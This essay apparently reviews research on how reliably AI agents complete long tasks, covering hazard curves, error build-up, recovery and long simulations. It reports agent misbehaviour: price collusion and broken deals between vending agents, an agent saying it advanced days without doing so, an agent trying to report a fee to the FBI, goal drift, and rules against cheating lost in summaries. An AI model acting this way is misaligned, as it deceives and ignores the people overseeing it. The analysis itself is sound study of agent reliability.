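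The formulas don't support that reading for a typical agent. If a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and a logistic curve have the same 50% horizon and the same slope at that point, the Weibull horizon is about 5 times shorter at 99% and 13 times shorter at 99.9%. It isn't 100 times shorter until about 99.999%. If the curves agree at 50% and 80% instead, as in the table, the Weibull horizon is only 2 times shorter at 99% and 4 times shorter at 99.9%. With equal slopes, a 20-fold gap at 99% would need a k of about 0.3, which is lower than Hamilton's value for people.

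Curves fitted to real results may not match this closely, so the gap could be larger for some models. It is small for Opus 4.6, where METR's adjusted horizons imply a 99% horizon of roughly 70 seconds on the logistic curve and 40 seconds on the Weibull. So Hamilton's tenfold gap at 99.9% is plausible, but the hundredfold gap probably applies to a much higher success rate, and Ord's factor of 20 looks too high.

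Ord's broader conclusion, that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, doesn't depend on that factor. Uncertainty about k alone moves the 99% horizon in the table from 9 minutes to 31 seconds. METR also tried a logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once every 100 to 200 attempts. This curve predicted the missing results about as well as the usual one, and an agent that followed it would have no 99.9% horizon.

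Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, ideally independent of one another, to tell the Weibull and logistic curves apart. METR's older suite has 228 tasks. Hamilton's example gives both curves a failure rate of 0.01%, which is apparently another misprint, because no number of tasks could separate two equal rates. The estimate makes sense if he meant 0.1% for one of them. A standard calculation, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, then gives about 10,600 tasks for each rate, or 21,000 in all. If the rates were 0.02% and 0.01%, it would take about 235,000 tasks for each.

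Long tasks would distinguish the curves with far less data. In the table, the Weibull with k = 0.6 gives 6% success on 100-hour tasks and the logistic gives 16%. By the same calculation, about 175 tasks for each rate would be enough. But METR's older suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and timing one person on 175 tasks of 100 hours each would take 17,500 hours. The newer suite from Kinniment and colleagues has longer tasks, so it is better for comparing the curves, though it would provide little evidence about very short tasks.

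### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

Even if k is about 0.6, we can't conclude that agents become more reliable as they work, because the same curve can arise when some tasks are riskier than others.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, and its hazard is constant at 1 failure per hour on the hard tasks and 0.02 per hour on the easy ones. The average hazard starts at (1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.51 per hour. It then falls because the hard tasks fail quickly, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks.

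| Hours of work | Hard tasks surviving | Easy tasks surviving | Average hazard per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 184 | 490 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 68 | 480 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 3 | 452 | 0.027 |

By hour 5, the average hazard is about one nineteenth of its starting value, although the hazard on each task has not changed. METR's chart would show the same pattern if tasks of every length were an equal mix of hard and easy. The agent would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 55% of two-hour tasks and 46% of five-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 67% success rate at one hour would fall to 14% at five hours.

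The average hazard could fall even if the hazard rose on every task. If the hazard climbed steadily over the five hours from 1 to 1.5 on the hard tasks and from 0.02 to 0.03 on the easy ones, the average would still drop from 0.51 to about 0.033.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and had also suggested that mixing people of different abilities might explain the human curve. The same objection therefore applies to Hamilton's comparison between people and AI. A k of 0.37 may mean that people are better at correcting their mistakes, or only that METR's contractors differed in skill.

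Zhao showed that any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, and any logistic curve of METR's type with β of 1 or less, exactly matches the average of some mixture of constant hazards. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but different hazards and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results, k came out at 0.53, close to Hamilton's values for real agents. Better measurements of the same curve wouldn't distinguish a hazard that falls during a task from a mixture of constant hazards, because both explanations predict exactly the same success rates.

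METR's results for GPT-5 showed that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty, so at least part of the apparent fall in hazard must come from mixing easier and harder tasks.

Both explanations imply the same hazard for a run in progress. In the example, an agent that has completed five hours' worth of a task has a hazard of 0.027 per hour, whether it has improved or is simply on an easy task. The explanations imply different hazards if the agent is restarted on the same task. The new run would start at about 0.027 if the fall came from mixing, because the task is almost certainly an easy one, but at 0.51 again if the agent had become more reliable by working.

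### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on each task, so its data contain some of this information. Zhao's model gives every task its own difficulty, Z, and the same shape, k, so that one run on a task of length t succeeds with probability exp(−Z × t^k). Four independent runs all succeed with probability exp(−4Z × t^k), which is also the probability of one success on an equally difficult task 4^(1/k) times as long. If the mix of difficulties is the same at every length, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is therefore the ordinary 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/k).

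The factor would be 4 if the hazard were constant and about 10 if it truly fell, with k = 0.6. In Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, the actual factor is only 2.3 to 2.4. This corresponds to a k of about 1.6 in Zhao's model, which means the hazard rises.

Zhao's own analysis of the individual runs supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. None of the main checks found a clearly falling hazard. For all five leading models in METR's older data release, and three of five in the newer one, the results ruled out a constant or falling average hazard, given the statistical model's assumptions. But when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, the newer data no longer ruled this out for any of ten leading models. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper, written independently, that found k above 1 after allowing for differences between tasks.

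These results count against Hamilton's explanation, but they are weak evidence that the hazard rises. One reason is that runs launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server. Their results would then agree more often than those of independent runs, which would make the estimate of k too high. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing runs from different batches, but that doesn't rule out faults common to all batches.

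More seriously, the calculation treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a ten-hour task. A longer task may be harder from its first minute, perhaps because it comes with longer instructions or more files to read. Failures would then rise steeply with task length even if the hazard stayed constant within each run. In Zhao's experiment with the small model Qwen3-8B, 87% of runs got the first 24 arithmetic steps right when the task ended there, but only 72% did when it continued to 48 steps. Arithmetic is very different from agent work, so this shows only that the assumption can fail. We can't tell from METR's data whether it fails for their tasks, because no task appears at two lengths.

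### The missing failure times

METR's records contain the human time for each task and whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong. None of the analyses above used that timing, and Nguyen and Fithian state that they ignore how long the AI takes. Nobody has therefore observed in these data whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises over running time.

A light-bulb factory would be in a similar position if it checked each bulb only once, at a different age, and noted whether it still worked. It could still estimate how the risk of failure changes with age if all the bulbs were alike, but not if the older bulbs were also a different make. METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in kind as well as length, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

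Converting human time to running time adds another uncertainty. Suppose an agent's risk is a constant 1% per hour of human work. If it does ten human-hours of work in its first hour of running and twenty in its second, its failure rate per hour of running time roughly doubles. If it slows down, the rate falls. An operator therefore can't tell from k alone whether an agent is safer in its first hour or its tenth. The curves also describe only task failures, and a harmful action may be most likely at a different point in the run.

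Better data are not hard to collect. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* estimated a separate baseline risk for each step, which allowed the hazard to rise or fall over a run, though its 20-step runs were far shorter than a long coding job. When it is harder to tell at which step an agent made a mistake, Zhao suggests checking whether each run is still correct at a few preset points. Testers could also write a short and a long version of a task that begin with the same work, and compare how often the agent reaches the same checkpoint without an error.

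## Do errors build up within a single run?

METR's data don't record when a run went wrong, but several other research groups have followed agents step by step. Their findings depend heavily on what happens after a mistake. An agent that can never recover from an error needs to be nearly perfect at every step, while one that repairs most of its errors can make many and still finish.

### If every error is fatal

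Ord's chain of subtasks also works with single steps as the links. If an agent makes an error with probability ε on each step, whatever happened before, and any error ruins the run, the chance that it gets n steps right is

S(n) = (1 − ε)^n

| Error rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Half of runs have failed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | step 69 |
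| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | step 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | step 6,931 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solved the formula for the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s, which is ln s/ln(1 − ε). Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of run that the agent finishes half the time, from 69 steps to 138, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

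The median run on the software projects of Desai and colleagues took 2,347 steps. If every error made a run fail, an agent would have to err less than once in about 3,400 steps to finish half of the runs of that length. Real agents err far more often. In the coding runs studied by Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, every step was labeled correct or incorrect, and 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong. At that rate, half of all runs would contain an error by step 23, so agents that finish long jobs must be making many mistakes that don't cause the run to fail.

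### Adding recovery

Let R be the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do lasting damage. Only the remaining share, 1 − R, is fatal, and the formula becomes

S(n) = (1 − ε(1 − R))^n

The next table keeps the error rate at 1 in 100 and changes only the share repaired.

| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Half of runs have failed by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6% | 0.004% | step 69 |
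| 50% | 60.6% | 0.7% | step 138 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 36.8% | step 693 |
| 99% | 99.0% | 90.5% | step 6,931 |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can run ten times as long, the same gain as if it made a tenth as many errors. The last few percent matter most, because raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% multiplies the length of the run by ten again.

This version treats repair as instant. If repair takes time, a run can be in one of three states: healthy, in error but still recoverable, or failed. Suppose that on each step spent in error, the agent has an 18% chance of repairing the problem and a 2% chance of failing for good. It then repairs 18/20, or 90%, of its errors, and each error lasts five steps on average. With one new error per 100 healthy steps, the hazard settles at about 0.1% per step, as in the simple formula. But it starts at zero, because a new run has no errors in it yet,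 and takes about ten steps to get close to that level. We should therefore expect some rise in risk at the start of a run even if the agent never gets worse.

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classified the successful runs of several versions of an agent on 36 tasks. In 39% to 44% of those runs, the agent had made an error, noticed it and fixed it. Under the first formula, every run with a repaired error would have failed.

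Recovery varies a lot with the kind of work. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent made a mistake and still solved the task. Among runs with a mistake, 72% recovered on coding tasks but only 19% on general terminal tasks. Failing tests and error messages often exposed the coding agents' mistakes. The agents themselves were no more alert, and their own reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases. When nothing was visibly broken, agents across the study noticed their first mistake only about one time in seven.

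Agents that operate ordinary desktop software are also slow to detect their errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six models on workflows of 60 or more steps. Without a hint, the models detected their errors in only 20% to 38% of cases, and took an average of 9 to 42 steps to do so, depending on the model. By then, much of the work done since the error may depend on it.

Agents can also notice a problem without correcting the error that caused it. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents did respond to some problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the original error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the same false belief. Because the sample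 included only failed runs, it shows how recovery goes wrong but not how often it works.

### Do mistakes cause more mistakes?

Both formulas assume that one error doesn't change the chance of another. If every error is fatal, this assumption doesn't matter, because (1 − ε)^n depends only on the error rate of an agent that hasn't yet made an error. Errors can cause further errors only in runs that survive them, so any such effect works by making recovery harder.

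Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors build up within a single run. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a model that made a mistake on turn 5 could still get turn 6 right.

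Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best of the seven in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. With more wrong answers in the history, accuracy dropped further. For models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, length alone had almost no effect, but errors in the history still lowered accuracy. This is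 the best evidence that errors cause more errors, because the experimenters planted the earlier mistakes, so a hard problem can't have caused both the old errors and the new ones.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. The harness had deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, and in the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. An agent halfway through a software project can't ignore its earlier work like this, because its next action depends on it. Telling models to check their previous total each turn did not fix the problem. The Gemma 3 models improved at first but ran out of space for text sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking.

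Later work also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning solves the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models by showing them failed attempts at a problem before asking them to solve it. The models did worse than when they started fresh, though the drop was smaller for frontier models than for small open ones. One small model, GPT-OSS-20B, got steadily worse as it tried to refine its own answers. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put randomly chosen wrong answers to multiple-choice questions into the conversation, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a wrong answer already there.

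Only rough figures exist for the size of this effect in agents' work. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a statistical model, fitted to results on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, in which the error rate is 7.1 times higher once the history contains a failure. Treating retries as independent would overestimate the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48%, depending on the benchmark, looked like an agent repeating or building on its own mistakes.

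### Wrong steps come in clumps

Rahman and colleagues have the most useful step-by-step data on realistic work, with labels for every step in 565 coding runs and 1,851 terminal runs by models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families.

| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

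The next step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Differences between runs could produce this pattern even if errors never influenced each other, because a wrong step often means that the run was going badly throughout. For example, suppose 95% of steps belong to runs with an error rate of 1.5%, and the other 5% belong to runs with an error rate of 60%. If we pool all the steps, the next step is wrong 2.7% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, which is very close to the coding figures.

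The truth is probably a mixture of both. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges classify each mistake as fresh or as a consequence of an earlier one. Fresh mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of runs and 39% in the last third, so late mistakes were more often caused by earlier ones. However, two judges agreed only moderately on these labels, and the share of fresh mistakes can fall even if agents make just as many of them.

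The failed runs that Wang and colleagues collected show the same long delay between cause and effect. In the larger of their two collections, the error that led to the failure came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. If agents made such errors at a constant rate, a median that early would mean that only about 2.5% of runs avoided one. Agents may be more likely to go wrong near the start, when they choose a plan. Or the runs may have dragged on after the errors, which would make the errors look early as a fraction of the whole.

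The apparent hazard therefore depends on how the tester dates each failure. For the same set of failures, the risk seems highest near the start of a run if the tester records when the original error occurred, and near the end if the tester records when its result became visible.

The step-level evidence also comes from older models. Rahman and colleagues took their coding and terminal runs from existing collections, and Wang and colleagues used runs from collections first published in 2025. Neither set of error rates describes the agents released since the autumn of 2026. Newer models presumably make fewer errors per step. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* found that the models with the highest success rates from a clean start were generally also the best at recovering, so newer models may recover better too, but how much better is unknown.

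### Does success fall faster than the formula predicts?

If each error makes further errors more likely and recovery gets harder, long tasks might succeed less often than (1 − ε)^n predicts. Khanal and colleagues report that they do. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, divided evenly among four lengths, and collected 23,392 runs. With the simpler of their two harnesses, average success was 76.3% on short tasks (up to 5 minutes of human work), 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones (30 minutes to two hours) and 52.1% on very long ones.

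Their prediction treats a long task as four short ones, so a model's expected success rate on long tasks is its short-task rate to the fourth power. They cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22% on long tasks against a predicted 33%. But on average, the ten models did better than predicted. The average short-task rate was 76.3%, which gives a prediction of 34%, while the actual long-task average was 50.5%. That comparison is a little unfair because the models differ so much, but applying the rule to each model separately and averaging the results still gives only 46%. Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse.

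Medium tasks, which the rule treats as two short ones, fit the claim slightly better: they average 60%, against a prediction of 62%. Overall, the results don't consistently show success decaying faster than the formula predicts. The factor of four also favors the claim, because a long task takes a person at least six times as long as a short one. With a factor of six, the prediction from the average would be 20%.

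The paper's mathematical argument has a mistake in it as well. Khanal and colleagues reason that if errors tend to occur together, a run is less likely to be free of them. For two steps with the same error rate ε, the chance that both go right is

(1 − ε)² + c

where c is the covariance of the two errors, a number that is positive when they tend to occur together. With ε = 10%, independent steps both go right 81% of the time. If the two errors *always* occur together, both steps go right 90% of the time. For a given overall error rate, clumping leaves more runs untouched, and the runs that do go wrong contain more errors each.

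Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs before completing even the first part of the task, but 25% of its very long ones. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. The simpler reading is that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning, a possibility Zhao couldn't rule out in METR's data. Khanal and colleagues instead see this as errors reinforcing one another, but a run that fails in its first part hasn't had much time for errors to build up.

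They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses track of its task and starts calling tools in no sensible order. Their detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on very long tasks, at a median of step 17, and hardly any runs by weak models. But its threshold is 1.711 bits of entropy over a window of about five tool calls, so in effect it flags any agent that uses at least four different tools in quick succession. Competent agents do that on purpose, so the step-17 figure is poor evidence of a breakdown.

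### Making the same task longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, came closer to a fair test of length. Their benchmark, HORIZON, starts with a basic task and extends it, either by inserting steps that the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks.

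Success held fairly steady through the first extensions, then dropped sharply. The length at which it dropped varied by field, with the drop coming after very few extensions for web tasks and later for database tasks. If every subtask carried the same risk, success would have fallen by the same factor with each extension from the start, so the later subtasks must have carried more risk. Errors may have built up, but joining tasks also adds coordination work, and a longer run is more likely to overflow the model's memory.

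The researchers had an AI judge sort failures into seven types, including planning errors, mistakes carried over from earlier steps, and forgetting an instruction. They conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. The main text doesn't demonstrate this, because it breaks failures down by field, not by task length. Across all lengths, memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together accounted for 27.5% of failures. The sharp drop in success is well supported, but confirming the shift in failure types would require comparing short and long versions of the same tasks.

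*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes a bolder claim on weaker evidence. It covers 10,664 runs by nine small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on simple artificial tasks such as tracking account balances. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The decline may be real, but if the scoring compares each step with the true state of the accounts, one early mistake would make later balances wrong even when the model did the later sums correctly. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each turn against the model's own previous total.

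Mittal concludes that success follows the compounding formula with one fixed error rate per model and type of task. The study's most agent-like task contradicts this. Models had to follow a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of eight-link chains, which at a fixed error rate implies 76% on chains of 16, and it managed 13%. (Every success rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs for each.)

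A worse problem is that Mittal's projections to real workloads don't follow from the stated accuracy. Mittal gives an average accuracy of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks, but 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. The figures might be averages of separate projections for models and tasks with very different error rates, but even so, they are not a sound basis for planning a deployment.

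When Mittal shortened the history that models could see, success fell faster with length, whereas a shorter history helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. This difference deserves a follow-up, but the tasks may explain it. Sinha's models kept a running total, which requires only the previous answer, while Mittal's tracked several balances and lost information they still needed when the history was shortened.

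### A study that recorded when each run failed

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* has the kind of data that METR's lacks. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward, which ended the run and counted as failure, or wait for a larger one at the end. Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-3.1 and Llama-3.1-8B, produced 84,540 runs.

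About 17% of runs ended in failure. On average, the risk was highest at the first step, where 6.2% of runs failed. Runs that got past it had an average failure risk of 0.6% to 0.7% per step, roughly a tenth as high.

Hazard changed over a run in very different ways across models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B, most of the hazard came early. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had an early peak and a second one late in the run, a pattern that a simple pass rate would not have shown.

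The instructions had an even larger effect. Telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied its odds of giving in at any step by 8.65. Runs with the child prompt tended to end early, so part of the fall in the pooled hazard comes from mixing prompts, as it can from mixing tasks in METR's data. Giving in to temptation is also a choice the agent can make at any step, not a mistake that grows out of earlier ones. The study shows how to measure the timing of failures, but it provides little evidence on whether ordinary errors accumulate.

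### Rising within runs, falling across tasks

The experiments with planted errors show that, in at least some models, risk rises within a run after a mistake. Zhao's analysis of METR's repeated runs also leaned towards a rising hazard after adjusting for differences between tasks. But in Hamilton's curves the hazard falls as tasks get longer, and Khanal and colleagues' models did better on long tasks than a constant error rate would predict. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things.

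One reason is the mix of easy and hard tasks, explained in the previous section. Another is that Hamilton measured risk per hour of *human* work, and an agent's steps don't grow in proportion to human time. In Khanal and colleagues' coding tasks, a successful run typically takes 4 to 6 steps on a short task, which takes a human under 5 minutes, and 15 to 25 steps on a long one, which takes a human between 30 minutes and two hours. Here is a made-up pair of tasks in those ranges, with twice the risk per step on the long task because errors have built up.

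| | Short task | Long task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human time | 5 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Agent's steps | 5 | 20 |
| Average risk per step | 1% | 2% |
| Success rate | 95% | 67% |
| Average hazard per hour of human work | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The long task covers twelve times as much human work as the short one in only four times as many steps, so the hazard per hour of human work falls by a third even though the risk per step doubles. This fall occurs without mixing easy and hard tasks, though mixing them would make it steeper.

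Averaging over runs also hides how sharply an error raises the risk in its own run. In the three-state example above, the average hazard is about 0.1% per step. A healthy run can't fail on its next step, but a run with an unrepaired error has a 2% chance of failing, about 20 times the average, whether it is on step 30 or step 3,000. The average stays low because most runs still going at any moment are healthy.

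An operator can therefore learn more from a run's recent record than from its age. An agent that has just made several wrong steps is much more likely to fail than one that has run longer without errors. Restarting the struggling agent with an empty history should help if the old errors are causing the new ones, but not if the task is too hard for it. Even when a restart helps, clearing the history also discards the diagnosis of what went wrong, as *Feedback That Backfires* notes.

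## Which failures appear only in long runs?

An agent can take a wrong step at any time, but some failures depend on conditions that take time to develop, such as a full memory, a pile of unsold stock or a product reaching its expiry date. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports three runs of a simulated year with five agents, each running on a small model. Two runs reached the 52-week target. The third stopped after week 50 because the text the model had to read for week 51 had grown to the length limit, so the failure would not have appeared in a 50-week test.

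Most late failures are harder to explain. When an agent fails after weeks of work, the cause may be the length of the run, but it may also be a harder task, wider permissions or a new model that tries things older models didn't.

### Agents that run for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early long simulation, put an agent in charge of one vending machine. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 20 machines and a shared warehouse. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) required agents to watch weeks of replayed news, market prices and social media and act at the right moments. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns.

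| | Length of run | Runs | When things went wrong | Spread between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backlund and Petersson | up to 222 simulated days | 5 per model | sales stopped after 8 to 102 days on average, depending on the model | the best model sold 1,560 units on average and none in its worst run |
| Shi and colleagues | 180 simulated days | 3 per model | no collapse, but growth slowed in 13 of 15 runs | standard deviation of 11% to 46% of the mean |
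| Jin and colleagues | several simulated weeks | 3 to 6 per setup | after one week, in one run | the largest source of differences in score |
| Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | several per town, one reported | one population died out within four days | not reported |

The single vending machine is especially useful because the work never gets harder. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sends a helper to fill the machine. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens.

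Breakdowns usually began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived, sent the helper to stock them and got an error. It only had to check again later that day, but in a run of about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI. In one o3-mini run, the agent wrote for about 1,300 messages that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool that would do so. An agent can't make the delivery mistake until its first delivery is due, but each delivery is another chance to make it, so a longer run is more likely to break down even if the agent never gets worse.

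Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down when their memory filled up. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its record. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after it reached that limit, on average, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17, which they took as evidence that a growing record can't be the whole explanation. But the correlation is that low only because of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Without that model, it is 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't prove that full memories cause breakdowns, because a model that does little each day takes longer both to fill its memory and to stop selling.

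Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it longer and added hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. This version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson estimated that Vending-Bench runs are 10 to 100 times longer than those of some other long-run tests, but had not surveyed every benchmark.

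*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The coordination started once the models learned that their machines would compete, so having rivals and a way to reach them probably mattered more than the length of the run.

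AutoVend's agents also kept working. In all 15 runs, they ended with more money than they started with, although only GPT-6.1 Sol beat a simple rule-based program. In 13 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. The weather, the holidays and the agents' stock had also changed, so the slowdown may not mean the agents got worse, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that time caused it.

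In a ReLiveGym run, Claude Haiku produced a daily digest correctly for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to submit the missing digests on the last day. The harness deletes old text when the record gets too long but always keeps the instructions, so the agent could still read the instructions it had stopped following. This was one run, and Jin and colleagues don't give a rate for such lapses.

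Other ReLiveGym runs were bad from the start. When the task was to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, one agent that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while a run of the same model that woke every six hours scored 38. Agents rarely changed the interval they first chose. Starting three agents and following whichever had done best so far raised the average score in all six setups. The damage from a bad interval grows for weeks, but an operator can spot the problem in the first few days.

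The towns in Emergence World also diverged early. Akkil and colleagues gave every town the same rules and starting conditions and changed only the model. All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns. The Grok 4.1 Fast population died out within four days, amid violence and arson, and the GPT-5-mini population died out by the end. The clear differences appeared within the first week, so finding them didn't require the full 15 days, though an hour would probably have been too short.

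### Instructions that lose their hold

An agent can become less likely to follow an instruction as a conversation grows, even when the instruction is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compared rules that prohibit an action with rules that require one. Mistral Large 3, the worst case, obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It obeyed the requirements, such as including a status line, 100% of the time throughout. The paper suggests that the model keeps including the status line because each reply adds another example for it to follow. This failure doesn't necessarily take long to appear, since an agent can complete 25 turns in minutes.

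Goal drift is a broader version of the same problem, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed a simulated investment fund. The agent's real goal was to cut carbon emissions, but it first had to pursue profit for a set number of steps before returning to that goal. The researchers scored the ten steps after the switch back, with 20 runs per setup.

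The longer an agent had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had sought profit for 64 steps. In the hardest setting, though, it sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it had bought earlier.

To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift mostly disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's own messages with random text, and the agent did worse as the record held more such messages. Agents seem to copy whatever they have been doing, but the evidence is only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

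Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the fund simulation for 30 steps, ten times per model, with messages that pushed the agent towards the wrong goal. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed practically no drift. But Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in all the fund experiments. Results for most models varied widely from run to run.

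We can therefore infer little from a clean 30-step record about what a model will do once its history is full of bad examples. In a long run, those examples could come from a weaker model that worked on the job first or, as the experiments with planted errors suggest, from the agent's own earlier mistakes.

### Rules that vanish when the harness shortens the record

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a run nears that limit, most harnesses have the model write a summary, delete the rest and continue from the summary. This is called compaction. The agent loses any rule that the summary omits, unless it can find the rule elsewhere. This failure can't occur in a run that ends before its first compaction.

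*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studies a programming benchmark whose instructions include three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, although the harness included an instruction to keep the user's constraints in the summary. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back.

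Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. Models that compact more often make up a larger share of the later summaries. If they also leave out more rules, which seems likely here, the rise in omissions looks steeper than it is within any one run.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next compaction summary dropped 6% of the descriptions of what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its own files what it is building, but those files don't contain a request to stay out of a certain folder. A benchmark that grades only the finished program will miss this loss. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, task scores barely changed whether compaction came early or late.

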